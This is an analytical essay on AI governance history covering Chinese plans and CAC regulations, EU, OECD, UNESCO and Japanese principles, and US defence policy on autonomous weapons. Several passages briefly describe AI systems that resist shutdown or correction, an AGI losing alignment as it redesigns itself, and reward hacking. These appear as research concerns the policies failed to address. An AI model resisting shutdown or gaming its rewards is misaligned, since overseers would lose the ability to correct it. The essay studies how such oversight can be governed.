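The 2017 plan came closest to addressing loss of control when it promised to study shared international problems "such as robot alienation and safety supervision". It did not define "robot alienation". In Marxist writing, alienation means that something people have made becomes an outside power that dominates them, so the term may well refer to machines that escape human control. Even on that reading, the plan only promised to study the risk, and it set no budget or date for doing so.

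The council also wanted AI to support military command. Roberts and colleagues report that some members of the armed forces expected a battlefield "singularity", when AI would outpace human decision-making. Senior officials worried about an arms race. They feared that people would lose control of AI weapons once deployed, that states had no agreed norms for using them, and that misreadings could escalate into war. China supported restrictions on autonomous weapons while investing in military AI.

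### A command or a wish list?

Foreign readers could easily take the 2017 plan for an order from the central government. In it, the State Council praised the socialist system's ability to concentrate resources on large undertakings. It put a party-state leading group in charge of coordination, set up an office in the Ministry of Science and Technology to advance the plan, and asked for schedules and annual assessments.

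Drawing on a 2018 analysis by Matt Sheehan, Roberts and colleagues thought the plan was better described as a heavily incentivised "wish list". The central government described what it wanted, and companies and local governments chose which items to pursue. Provincial leaders served short terms and won promotion largely on economic performance, so they had good reason to act quickly. The city of Tianjin announced a $5 billion AI fund around the time the plan came out.

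The government endorsed a few companies as "national champions", assigning autonomous driving to Baidu, smart cities to Alibaba and medical imaging to Tencent. In return for following its priorities, the companies got easier finance and preference in bidding for contracts. The assignments were loose, and all the champions worked on smart cities, not just Alibaba. The State Council had also asked for AI in the courts, but by April 2020 no company had become the champion for that.

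The wish-list reading fits the commercial side of the plan best, since the State Council gave companies the main role in choosing technologies and setting product standards. It fits less well for basic research, where the council designed a single national megaproject and told existing science programmes to support it. Ministries also turned some general aims into instructions. For example, the industry ministry's three-year action plan set concrete measures of progress up to 2020, according to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018). The 2017 plan is therefore a poor guide to Chinese policy if read alone, a point for which Roberts and colleagues cite *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018). In that report, Jeffrey Ding, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, compared the plan with China's earlier science and technology plans and considered what China's ambitions meant for AI safety.

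If local officials could choose which items to pursue, they had less reason to pick the safety ones. A mayor could show higher output before the next promotion round by attracting an AI company, but would have had little to show for funding a test platform, and the council had set no targets in yuan for evaluation. Local governments also had a history of overspending. Coastal provinces had built far more port capacity than they needed, partly for prestige, and expected the central government to rescue failed projects.

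### Xi Jinping's remarks to the Politburo

On 31 October 2018 the Politburo, a group of the Communist Party's most senior leaders, held a study session on AI. The party uses these sessions to hear from an expert and to signal its priorities to lower officials. Gao Wen, a Peking University professor who sat on the advisory committee for the 2017 development plan, gave the lecture.

Xi spoke mainly about competition. He called AI "an important strategic handhold" for gaining the initiative in global science and technology, and wanted core technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands", according to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of the state news agency's account. In a single sentence on danger, near the end, he asked officials to analyse and prevent potential risks, which he did not specify, and to ensure that AI was "secure, reliable, and controllable", a phrase the council had used the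 year before.

Sheehan found no sign that Xi managed AI rules personally. State media did not credit him with directing them, and the rules lacked the uncompromising approach typical of policies he took over, such as the pandemic lockdowns. His words still mattered, because officials took them as a direction and worked out the details themselves.

The Politburo did not hold another study session on AI until 2025, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET 2025). It holds a session roughly every six weeks, so it studied about fifty other subjects in between. In April 2025 Beijing Review reported that Xi had called for early warning and emergency response systems, which the State Council had asked for in 2017.

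### Three texts on more advanced AI

Between May 2019 and September 2021, Chinese institutions published three sets of principles that at least partly concerned future systems:

| Text | Issued by | On advanced AI or control |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing AI Principles, 25 May 2019 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, with universities, research institutes and an industry league | Encourage continuous research on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence |
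| Governance Principles, 17 June 2019 | An expert committee of the science ministry | Keep researching and anticipating risks from "increasingly advanced AI" |
| Ethical Norms, 25 September 2021 | The same committee | Keep AI "always under human control" |

The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* are the only one of the three to name AGI and superintelligence. They also call for "strategic designs" to keep AI beneficial in the future, and for cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race". The call to avoid a race went further than Xi, who had wanted China to lead. Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) reported that the signatories included Peking and Tsinghua universities, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and a league of firms such as Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent.

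These bodies were close to the government but not part of it. The Beijing Academy had the backing of the science ministry and the city of Beijing, according to Packt Hub, a technology news site. TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles a step in the right direction* (2019) praised the acknowledgement of AGI risk but complained that the document lacked concrete steps. The official recognition here consisted of institutes with official support mentioning the risk and calling for research.

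The science ministry had created its expert committee that March. Its seven members were five academics and one person each from the online retailer JD.com and the facial-recognition firm Megvii. One of the academics was Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who had led the drafting of the Beijing principles. A similar clause appeared in the committee's text 23 days later, but without the words AGI or superintelligence. New America's *Translation* (2019) places the clause at the end of the eighth and last principle, on "agile governance". Perhaps the committee found the milder wording easier to agree on, since accepting the phrase "increasingly advanced AI" doesn't require believing that AGI is possible.

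The overlap in people was typical of the field. *China’s Artificial Intelligence Ethics Policy Development in an Emergent Community of Practice* (2022) traces Chinese policy on AI ethics to a fairly stable group from government, universities and business, led by government actors. An idea could therefore pass quickly from an institute to a ministry. MERICS's *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* called the ministry's version the most official formulation of China's approach to AI ethics up to that time. It also cautioned that "human rights" in the text did not imply liberal democratic values, and that "societal security" meant stability as the party defined it.

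The Ethical Norms of 2021 applied to anyone who managed, researched, developed, supplied or used AI, including private individuals. People were to have the right to refuse an AI service, stop interacting with it, and terminate an AI system at any time. The drafters listed privacy, bias, discrimination and fairness as the public concerns they had considered, so these rights may have been meant as much for customers stuck with an automated service as for cases where humans lose control of an AI system.

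The right to terminate a system helps when a company refuses to switch off its product, but not when the system itself has a reason to prevent shutdown, which is the problem Soares and his co-workers analysed. Engineers would first have to find a way to remove that reason. CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) notes that the committee specified neither a method of enforcing the norms nor any penalties.

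In March 2022 the party's Central Committee and the State Council told scientists and technology developers to set up internal ethics procedures, and named AI, the life sciences and medicine as areas of particular concern.

### Why the first binding rules were about recommendations

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), whose main job is to control online content, drafted both of the binding rules that followed, and the science ministry did not sign either.

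The Chinese Communist Party's concern about algorithms began with news feeds. In 2017 the party turned against apps from ByteDance, later known for TikTok, because algorithms rather than editors decided what each user read. The party saw this as a threat to its power to set the public agenda. In December 2020 its Central Committee called for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes (fabricated images, video or audio of real people). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published draft provisions on recommendation algorithms for public comment on 27 August 2021 and issued the final version on 31 December. The provisions took effect on 1 March 2022.

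Sheehan traced how other concerns joined the original one. Academics and journalists had documented the dangerous schedules that algorithms set for food-delivery riders, and the public was angry. The CAC therefore required companies that dispatch workers by algorithm to protect those workers' pay and rest. A wider campaign against large technology firms added limits on unreasonable price differences between customers. Users gained the right to switch off personalised recommendations, to delete the tags companies had assigned them, and to get an explanation when an algorithm significantly affected their interests.

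Several changes came between the draft and the final text, according to DigiChina's *Translation* (2022):

- Three more agencies joined the CAC, responsible for telecommunications, policing and market regulation.
- A new article banned the use of algorithms for monopolistic behaviour, probably at the market regulator's request.
- Another new article prohibited algorithmic fake news and required news services to hold a permit.
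- Providers had to attend to the needs of elderly users, including protection from fraud.
- A ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags" disappeared.

Agencies gained influence during the revision, and citizens gained some protections and lost one.

The provisions still centered on controlling information. Companies had to promote "mainstream value orientations" and present suitable content on front pages and in lists of popular searches. They could not circulate news from outlets the state had not approved, or manipulate the search lists to influence public opinion.

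### The algorithm registry

The CAC also created a registry. A company had to file if its service had "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", in other words if it could influence what many people thought or did. The procedure had four steps:

1. Within ten working days of starting the service, the company submitted its name, the form of the service, its field of use, the type of algorithm, a report assessing the algorithm's security, and the text it proposed to make public. Sheehan adds that it also had to disclose the datasets used for training.
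2. The CAC or its local office checked that the file was complete and, if so, issued a number within 30 working days.
3. The CAC published a limited version of the filing, and the company displayed the number on its website or app.
4. The company reported any change to the filed information within ten working days.

The rules let a company start a service before filing, and it received a registration number if its documents were complete, with no test of whether the algorithm was safe. On paper, then, the registry was not a licensing system. Companies also had to carry out a separate security assessment, and officials could inspect them and order corrections. A company that refused to correct a failure to file faced a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000), a trivial sum for a large platform. The authorities could also suspend its information updates, which would hurt a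 news feed far more.

Companies clearly had to take such rules seriously, since some made more than five filings for a single app, though some foreign commentators dismissed the rules because the party could ignore them whenever it liked. It is less clear how much the officials learned. At early meetings CAC staff reportedly "displayed little understanding of the technical details", and company representatives resorted to metaphors. Sheehan saw these meetings as an awkward but probably necessary stage, after which the CAC could reuse both the registry and its new expertise.

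The filing threshold, which matters most for advanced AI risk, depended on a system's influence over the public rather than its capability. A simple program that ranked celebrity news could meet it, while a far more capable system that a laboratory used only internally would not, because the provisions covered only internet information services. The registry gave officials a way to ask developers how they had trained and assessed a system, but officials used it first for the systems that worried the party.

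### The deep-synthesis provisions

Face-swap videos brought deepfakes to public attention in China, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024). Regulators first took temporary measures in particular areas and asked policy analysts and technical organisations to study the options. Tencent, which had a commercial interest in the technology, promoted the neutral-sounding term "deep synthesis". The CAC adopted the term for its draft of 28 January 2022 and kept it in the final provisions of 25 November.

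The *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) cover, for example, apps that put one person's face on another's body. A company offering such an app must verify users' identities, for instance from a phone or identity-card number, before letting them publish anything. It must also prompt them to get the consent of the person whose face they are editing. It must screen uploads and outputs for illegal or "negative" material, keep logs, and report what it finds. Every output must carry a technical mark that does not interfere with its use, and a face swap that might mislead the public also needs a conspicuous label, which nobody may remove. The company must assess the security of its face-editing tool and, if the app can influence public opinion, enter it in the registry. The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

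Some of these rules protect ordinary people, above all those on consent and labelling. The real-name requirement and the ban on fake news also make it easier to find and punish critics. The rules define "training data" and "immersive scenes" but not "fake news", which leaves the authorities free to decide what counts.

Roberts's *Governing Artificial Intelligence in China and the European Union* describes innovation as the primary focus of China's AI strategy, while Sheehan puts information control first among the aims of China's regulations. The two views are compatible because the State Council's plan was mostly about building an industry, and the CAC's rules limited how that industry could influence public opinion. Sheehan thought that a wish to lead the world in regulation mattered little. The provisions on recommendations did not contain the term "artificial intelligence", and Chinese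 analysts had hoped to learn from the EU's AI Act, but it was taking too long.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) finished the deep-synthesis provisions five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The provisions covered software that writes text or answers questions, so on paper they already applied to chatbots. But the CAC decided that rules written for deepfakes were not enough, and published draft measures on generative AI in April 2023. It also kept using the older rules, and its *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cite both sets of provisions as part of their legal basis.

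## European, OECD and UNESCO principles, 2017–2021

On 16 February 2017, the European Parliament acknowledged in a resolution that AI might one day exceed human intelligence. An earlier draft had gone further and raised concerns about the survival of the human species. Over the next four years, an EU expert group, the OECD, the G20 and UNESCO all adopted AI principles, but none went as far as that draft.

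### The Parliament's resolution on robots

The European Parliament cannot propose EU laws itself, but it can ask the European Commission, the EU's executive, to do so. It made such a request in *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), which was mainly about who should pay when a robot causes damage. Members adopted it by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to the summary in the Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*.

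The Luxembourg socialist Mady Delvaux had written the first draft in May 2016. Parltrack's *Activities of Kaja KALLAS related to 2015/2103(INL)*, a record of amendments, preserves its wording. Delvaux warned that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades". If people did not prepare, this might threaten their ability to control their own creation, to direct their own destiny and "to ensure the survival of the species". Kaja Kallas, an Estonian liberal who later became her country's prime minister, proposed deleting the passage. The Parliament kept only a clause saying that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "in the long-term", and dropped the rest of the warning. The passage was a recital, an introductory clause that gives reasons for a text, so neither version would have obliged anyone to act.

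Delvaux had wanted research programmes that included a way to check results in the short term. The adopted resolution instead called for research into the "possible long-term risks and opportunities" of robotics and AI. It also called for a public dialogue to start as soon as possible.

Members of the Parliament also thought it essential that humans have control over intelligent machines "at all times". In an annex they proposed a voluntary code for engineers and a model licence for designers. Designers were to build in kill switches and make robots' actions reversible, and each robot would carry a model of which actions it could undo and how. Some actions, such as giving an injection, would be harder to reverse than others, such as moving furniture. The Parliament did not discuss machines that might resist being switched off.

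The law that members requested would not have covered the machines described in the recital. It was meant to address legal questions foreseeable in the next 10 to 15 years, and a "smart robot" had to have "at least a minor physical support". AlphaGo, as software only, would probably not have qualified. The resolution's most famous idea, that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons", was also about compensation. If nobody could trace a robot's decision to a particular human, the victim could claim from the robot, presumably through insurance or a fund.

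### Fifty-two experts and the word "trustworthy"

In June 2018 the Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, with 52 members from companies, universities and civil society. One member was Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped build Skype and later co-founded a Cambridge research centre on existential risk. The Commission asked the group for ethics guidelines first, then recommendations on policy and investment.

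The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 18 December 2018. The draft required trustworthy AI to have an "ethical purpose", which included respect for fundamental rights and existing law, and to be technically robust, since people with good intentions can still do harm if they have not mastered the technology. In the final guidelines of 8 April 2019, the group made lawfulness a separate requirement and defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust.

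The word also had a commercial purpose. The group expected trust to make people more willing to use AI, and hoped that ethics would become a European brand. Andrus Ansip, a vice-president of the Commission, called ethical AI "a win-win proposition" that could give Europe a competitive advantage, according to *EU unveils ethics guidelines for artificial intelligence* (2019). The Commission wanted to promote Europe's AI sector, which had fallen behind those of China and the United States.

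### What changed between December and April

The draft's section on "critical concerns" covered uses of AI that might conflict with the group's principles. The members stated at the top of the section that they could not agree on how serious these concerns were. They called the part on the longer term "highly controversial" and asked the public for help. The consultation closed on 1 February 2019 with over 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018).

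| Subject | Draft, December 2018 | Guidelines, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the document | First chapter, directly after the ethical principles | Near the end, after a list of AI's opportunities |
| Members' disagreement | Stated twice | Not mentioned |
| Scoring of citizens | "Citizens should never be subject to systematic scoring by government", plus a longer passage on scoring as a concern | First sentence cut; scoring needs a clear justification and has to be proportionate and fair |
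| Automatic identification, for instance by face recognition | Where law or core values do not clearly warrant it, the default assumption is that the person has not consented | Still a strong concern, but without the default assumption |
| Autonomous weapons | Support for the Parliament's call for a binding European position, with a remark that such weapons can reduce collateral damage | Support kept, remark cut |
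| AGI | In the main text, with a footnote on how it could lose alignment | Only in a footnote, as something many people consider unrealistic |
| Response to long-term risks | Keep them in consideration and invest resources in reducing the uncertainty | Assess them regularly |

The treatment of AGI changed most. In December the group had warned that an AGI improving itself without supervision "might lose alignment with human values", even if its designers had carefully built them in, because its goals might not survive each redesign. The American task force of 2016 had asked for research on the same problem. The European group added an argument like Beckstead and Ord's, that even a very low probability of very great harm justified spending something to learn more.

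The draft named two other distant possibilities. One was artificial consciousness, which the group feared could create large amounts of suffering in machines. The other was artificial moral agents, systems that reach their own moral judgements and act on them. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the group, had written about machine suffering and is the most likely source of the first example.

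The group dropped the explanation of lost alignment from the April text. In one footnote, it listed AGI, superintelligence and artificial consciousness as examples that some people gave of long-term concerns. It still thought the subject deserved attention because of the possible impact and the uncertainty, but it did not say what could go wrong or suggest spending money on the question.

The group softened parts of the draft, but it made the passage on autonomous weapons slightly firmer and extended its concern about large-scale moral scoring from public authorities to private companies. The clearest loss was the sentence on government scoring, one of the draft's few flat prohibitions.

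### Metzinger's charge of "ethics washing"

Metzinger attacked the guidelines in a newspaper article on the day the Commission presented them. He wrote that he and Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning researcher at the online retailer Zalando, had spent months drawing up "red lines", things that nobody should ever do with AI in Europe. Their list included autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens and, in principle, AI that people could no longer understand or control. By his account, the group's chair, the former Nokia executive Pekka Ala-Pietilä, asked him to take out the word "non-negotiable", and industry representatives and other members then insisted on removing the phrase "red lines" altogether.

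At least part of the softening must have happened before any text was public, because the December draft already gave the section the milder title "critical concerns". Comparing the two published versions therefore shows only the later changes, and the evidence for the earlier ones is mainly Metzinger's account.

In extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre as *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he called the result "a compromise of which I am not proud" and the guidelines "deliberately vague". He thought the debate served as decoration for a large investment strategy. He also called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", because only humans can be trustworthy, and reliable AI would only make a dishonest government more effective at behaving badly. The Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch and a group of Swiss researchers had also objected to the concept in *‘Trustworthy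 AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, a comment on the December draft.

The conceptual objection is the weaker one. The group had explained that trust in AI included trust in the laws governing it and in the companies and public bodies running it, so it had not simply confused machines with people. The dishonest government would also fail the test, because its AI would be neither lawful nor ethical.

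Defenders had three replies to the charge that the guidelines were a substitute for real limits. Metzinger himself thought the guidelines were still "the best in the world on the subject" and that the United States and China had nothing comparable. Luciano Floridi, an Oxford philosopher who also sat on the group, praised them in Nature Machine Intelligence as a clear benchmark for judging AI systems. And the group had stated in its draft that it did not intend the guidelines to replace or discourage regulation.

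Later events partly support the defenders. In June 2019 the group recommended that governments ban the large-scale scoring of individuals, and the Commission's draft AI Act of 2021 included a ban on some scoring by public authorities. This red line had moved from the ethics text to legal texts, where it could do more good. The red line against AI that people can no longer control did not return in the same way. The group wanted human oversight of particular systems but never named a kind of AI that nobody should build.

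### Seven requirements for an ambulance service

The December draft listed ten requirements for trustworthy AI. The group merged eight of them into four (robustness with safety, for example), kept transparency and accountability, and added one on society and the environment, making seven in total. These apply to any AI system, from a song recommender to a medical device. To see what they involve, suppose a city buys software that answers emergency calls, judges how urgent each one is and sends an ambulance.

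| Requirement | What the city should do | What the city still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Let human dispatchers watch the system and overrule it | How many calls one dispatcher can realistically watch |
| Technical robustness and safety | Test the software on rare events such as a train crash, and have a fallback if it fails | How many wrong decisions are acceptable |
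| Privacy and data governance | Protect callers' medical details and check the quality of the records used for training | Who on the staff needs access to the recordings |
| Transparency | Log the reasons for each decision and tell callers that they are talking to a machine | How detailed an explanation has to be |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Check that callers with strong accents do not wait longer | Whether outlying villages are entitled to the same waiting time as the centre |
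| Societal and environmental well-being | Consider the effects on dispatchers' work and on energy use | How much these matter compared with faster help |
| Accountability | Allow audits and give patients a way to seek redress | Who carries out the audit |

The requirements can conflict. If the city stations more ambulances near the villages, people in the centre will wait longer, and the average wait may get worse. The group wanted organisations to document such trade-offs, and not to go ahead with a system in that form if no ethically acceptable trade-off existed. However, the organisation that wants to use the system also decides whether a trade-off is acceptable.

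Under the requirements, people would probably catch an ordinary mistake in the system's objective. If the city rewards the software for a short average time between call and arrival, it might learn to send crews to nearby sprained ankles before distant heart attacks. Dispatchers would notice, the logs would show the pattern, and the city would change the objective. But this correction depends on people seeing the mistake, understanding it and still being able to intervene. The argument for advanced AI risk concerns systems for which people may no longer be able to do these things.

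The group had partly seen the problem. In its draft, it required more testing and stricter governance for systems with more autonomy, and warned that systems must "continue to behave as intended when feedback signals become sparser". The warning describes the scalable oversight problem from Amodei's list. But the group proposed no way to solve it, and set no limit on autonomy beyond which no amount of testing would be enough.

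After a trial that closed on 1 December 2019, the group turned the requirements into a final assessment list in July 2020. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* describes the list as a self-assessment checklist for organisations that build or use AI. One question was whether the organisation had provided a stop button or another way to abort an operation safely. An organisation could answer yes without demonstrating this to anyone. The guidelines had more force where research funding was involved. Officials who oversee research ethics built on them in the European Commission's *Ethics by design and ethics of use approaches for artificial intelligence*, which covers all research activities that develop or use AI.

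### Japan's principle of controllability

Japan began seeking international agreement on AI before the EU did. In April 2016 its communications minister, Sanae Takaichi, proposed a set of principles for AI research to her G7 counterparts. An expert panel at her ministry expanded these into nine principles and published them in July 2017 as draft guidelines "for International Discussions".

The third principle was controllability. Developers were to assess in advance whether people could keep control of a system, for example by running it in a laboratory or a sandbox (a closed test environment). They were also to consider whether humans, or other already-trusted AI systems, could supervise it effectively and, if necessary, shut it down, disconnect it from networks or repair it. The panel gave reward hacking as an example of what could go wrong.

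This was closer to the technical argument for AI risk than anything in the principles that the OECD and UNESCO later adopted. It addressed the possibility that developers could lose control of a system during development, whereas the European requirement of human oversight mostly concerned systems in use. The idea of having trusted AI systems supervise others also anticipated a method that safety researchers later pursued seriously. However, developers only had to "pay attention" to controllability, and the guidelines were not binding.

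### The OECD and the G20

On 17 May 2019, the foreign ministers of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, agreed to study whether a legal framework for AI was feasible, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Five days later, the OECD adopted the first AI principles agreed between governments. All 36 member countries, including the United States and Japan, adhered to them, as did Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania.

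The OECD called five of its principles values-based:

1. AI should benefit people and the planet through inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.
2. Those who develop or run AI should respect human rights, democratic values and fairness.
3. They should be transparent, so that people can understand and challenge results.
4. AI systems should be robust, secure and safe.
5. Those who develop or run AI systems should be accountable for how they work.

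Five further recommendations told governments to invest in research, for instance, and to prepare workers for change.

The fourth principle is the most relevant to advanced AI. Systems should work properly throughout their life and pose no "unreasonable safety risk" under normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions. Developers and operators should keep records that let others trace what happened, and should manage risks continuously at every stage. This wording is broad enough to include a system more intelligent than people. If a laboratory trained a system that it could not reliably switch off, a critic could fairly call this an unreasonable safety risk. However, the OECD did not define "unreasonable", and the laboratory could reply that its precautions matched the rest of the industry's. The OECD did not add until 2024 that people should be able to override, repair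 or safely shut down a system that threatens to cause undue harm.

In June 2019, under Japan's presidency, the G20 adopted the OECD's five values-based principles almost unchanged. This brought in China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, which were outside the OECD agreement. The G20 made clear that the principles were not binding. The United States and China had agreed to the same words on AI safety in only a few weeks, which would hardly have been possible if the words had required either country to do anything specific.

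### The UNESCO Recommendation

UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. UNESCO had 193 member states, far more than the OECD, but the United States had left at the end of 2018. The G20 principles therefore remained the only one of these texts that both the United States and China had accepted.

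The UNESCO text is much longer than the OECD's, with ten principles and eleven policy areas, including gender, culture and the environment. It is also firmer in places. States agreed that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, which restored a limit that the EU's experts had removed from their guidelines. They also agreed that people should not hand life-and-death decisions to AI systems, and that these systems should not have legal personality, which ruled out the European Parliament's idea of electronic persons. None of this was enforceable, and China supported the text while its government made extensive use of surveillance technology.

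UNESCO warned that AI systems could in the long term challenge people's sense of their own experience and agency, and so affect how humans understand themselves. This concern was separate from control, since it might arise even with perfectly obedient systems. UNESCO's principle of human oversight allowed people to hand over control in limited contexts, as long as humans made that decision and stayed responsible. UNESCO did not consider that the decision might be impossible to reverse if a system resisted correction.

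### What principles could do about advanced AI

By 2019 there were so many sets of principles that researchers had begun to count them. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, of the university ETH Zurich, collected 84 documents from governments, companies and other organisations, and published the results that September. They sorted the contents under eleven headings. No heading appeared in all 84 documents, but five appeared in more than half:

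| Heading | Documents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | 87% |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | 81% |
| Avoiding harm | 60 | 71% |
| Responsibility | 60 | 71% |
| Privacy | 47 | 56% |

Jobin and her colleagues found that the agreement was partly superficial, because the documents differed on what the principles meant, why they mattered and how to apply them. Control over very capable systems was not one of the eleven headings. Some of it fell under avoiding harm, along with ordinary safety and security, so the count does not show how many organisations had considered it.

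This kind of agreement had some value, partly because general principles that name no technology stay relevant as technology changes. The OECD's principles applied to chatbots in 2022 without any change, whereas China's regulator decided it needed new rules. Legislators could also borrow from such principles, and the Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI drew on the seven requirements. The principles gave officials from rival countries a shared vocabulary for a first conversation about safety. Because nearly every text included robustness and human oversight, a government that later wanted to act on advanced AI could present its action as carrying out principles it had already accepted.

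The principles were much less useful for deciding whether anyone should build a particular system. A government making that decision would need a threshold, such as a level of capability at which a developer has to stop and prove that it can keep control of the system, and somebody outside the company to check the proof. None of the principles supplied either. Most of the drafters were thinking of products that people already used, for which complaints and later corrections are often good enough.

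Drafting by consensus made this hard to change. Texts that depend on broad agreement tend to lose claims that some participants find embarrassing or far-fetched, whether or not the claims are true. Delvaux's sentence about survival and the EU expert group's footnote on lost alignment both disappeared this way, and China's expert committee had chosen similarly mild wording in 2019. Consensus is a reasonable way to settle a statement of shared values but a poor way to judge an unlikely danger. The EU group had at least asked for regular assessments of its long-term concerns, but it did not say who should make them, and its mandate ended in July 2020.

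## US defence, intelligence and the National Security Commission on AI, 2012–2022

By November 2012, more than six years before the OECD adopted its AI principles, the US Defense Department had a rule for weapons that choose their own targets, and its officers and officials had to follow it. Military bodies came to AI safety through the practical questions of whether a weapon will do what its commander expects and who is responsible if it does not. They had reason to ask after 2003, when US Patriot missile batteries in Iraq mistakenly shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

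### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually called Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a person has selected. The directive bans neither kind but makes some weapons much harder to approve than others.

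| Weapon | Example | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | A missile that homes in on the aircraft a pilot has picked | The ordinary weapons process |
| Autonomous but supervised, defending a crewed base, ship or vehicle from sudden attack, and never selecting people as targets | A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles | The ordinary weapons process |
| Autonomous, using non-lethal and non-physical force against equipment | A drone that finds radars and jams them | The ordinary weapons process |
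| Any other | A drone that searches an area and bombs the tanks it finds | Two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, before development and again before use |

Every weapon has to pass realistic tests against opponents who adapt, and the testers have to look for "unanticipated emergent behavior". After any software change, they must test again that the safety features still work. Operators need a clear procedure for switching functions off. If a drone carrying semi-autonomous weapons loses its radio link, it must not pick new targets. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the conditions for senior approval, except the legal review.

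These demands are stricter than any in the civilian principles that followed. However, the directive's main policy section describes loss of control as loss "to unauthorized parties", such as an enemy who hacks the weapon. The directive also excludes cyberspace systems, so a program that attacked computer networks on its own did not need the three signatures.

Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) called the Pentagon's directive the first policy by any country on fully autonomous weapons, which did not yet exist. The Pentagon had issued it two days after Human Rights Watch published its own report on these weapons. In *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Gubrud (2012), writing for a campaign group of scientists, said the directive looked at first glance like "a stony rejection" of the group's call for a broad ban, because the Pentagon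 clearly expected to build and use such weapons.

### Human control or human judgment

Diplomats began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014, under a United Nations treaty on conventional weapons that already restricted landmines and blinding lasers. The advocacy group Article 36 wanted states to require "meaningful human control" over attacks. The United States preferred the phrase in its own directive, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

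Control suggests that a person can steer or stop the weapon while it is attacking, whereas a commander can exercise judgment much earlier, when deciding where to send the weapon and for how long. A torpedo that hunts submarines in an empty stretch of ocean might meet the American standard of judgment but fail the campaigners' standard of control, because nobody can call it back.

The best defence of the American wording came later, from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in 2018. It argued that a weapon may need frequent human authorisation in a city, where the scene changes quickly, but very little under water. A rule requiring human approval of each step might push commanders towards unguided bombs, which kill more bystanders. NSCAI also cited a study which found that misidentified targets caused about half of the incidents in which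 US forces killed or injured civilians in Afghanistan. Better recognition software might reduce such mistakes.

The phrase is weak because the Pentagon decides what is appropriate. When it reissued the directive in January 2023, it kept the wording, and Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that it had missed a chance to remove the ambiguity. Just Security, a legal forum, made the more basic objection that the user's judgment covers less than the phrase implies, because the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose a specific target and these weapons are inherently unpredictable.

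In 2019 the states in the talks agreed on 11 non-binding guiding principles. By 2021 they had still not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon. The talks worked by consensus, so any one state could block a treaty, and there was still no treaty by the end of 2022.

### Five principles and the word "governable"

In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against their company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. That year defence officials asked the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, to propose ethical principles for military AI. The board spent 15 months consulting soldiers, academics and the public, and voted on its proposals in October 2019. The Pentagon adopted five principles on 24 February 2020:

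- **Responsible:** staff use judgment and care, and remain answerable for what AI systems do.
- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** staff understand the technology, and others can audit its data and methods.
- **Reliable:** each system has a well-defined use, and engineers test it for that use throughout its life.
- **Governable:** people can detect unintended consequences and stop the system.

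The last principle requires "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The board had asked for "human or automated disengagement" and had specifically mentioned escalatory behaviour (actions that could widen a conflict). The Pentagon dropped both details. Its shorter wording still covers them but gives engineers less guidance.

Suppose the navy sends a crewless patrol boat to watch a strait, and the boat starts heading for a fishing fleet at high speed. Somebody has to know the boat's normal behaviour well enough to notice that this is wrong. The order to stop has to reach the boat in time, over a radio link that an enemy may be jamming. Stopping also has to be safe, since a stopped boat could drift into a shipping lane and cause a collision there. An automatic cut-out would act faster than a person and would not need the radio. But it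 might trigger when nothing is wrong, and an enemy who learned how it worked could use it to disable the boat.

Engineers can work on all of these problems with ordinary methods, because the boat has no reason to prevent its own shutdown. A system that had such a reason would need more than a switch, and the principle does not include research on that case. The principle resembles Japan's principle of controllability, but the Pentagon has the advantage of buying its own systems and can refuse any that fail.

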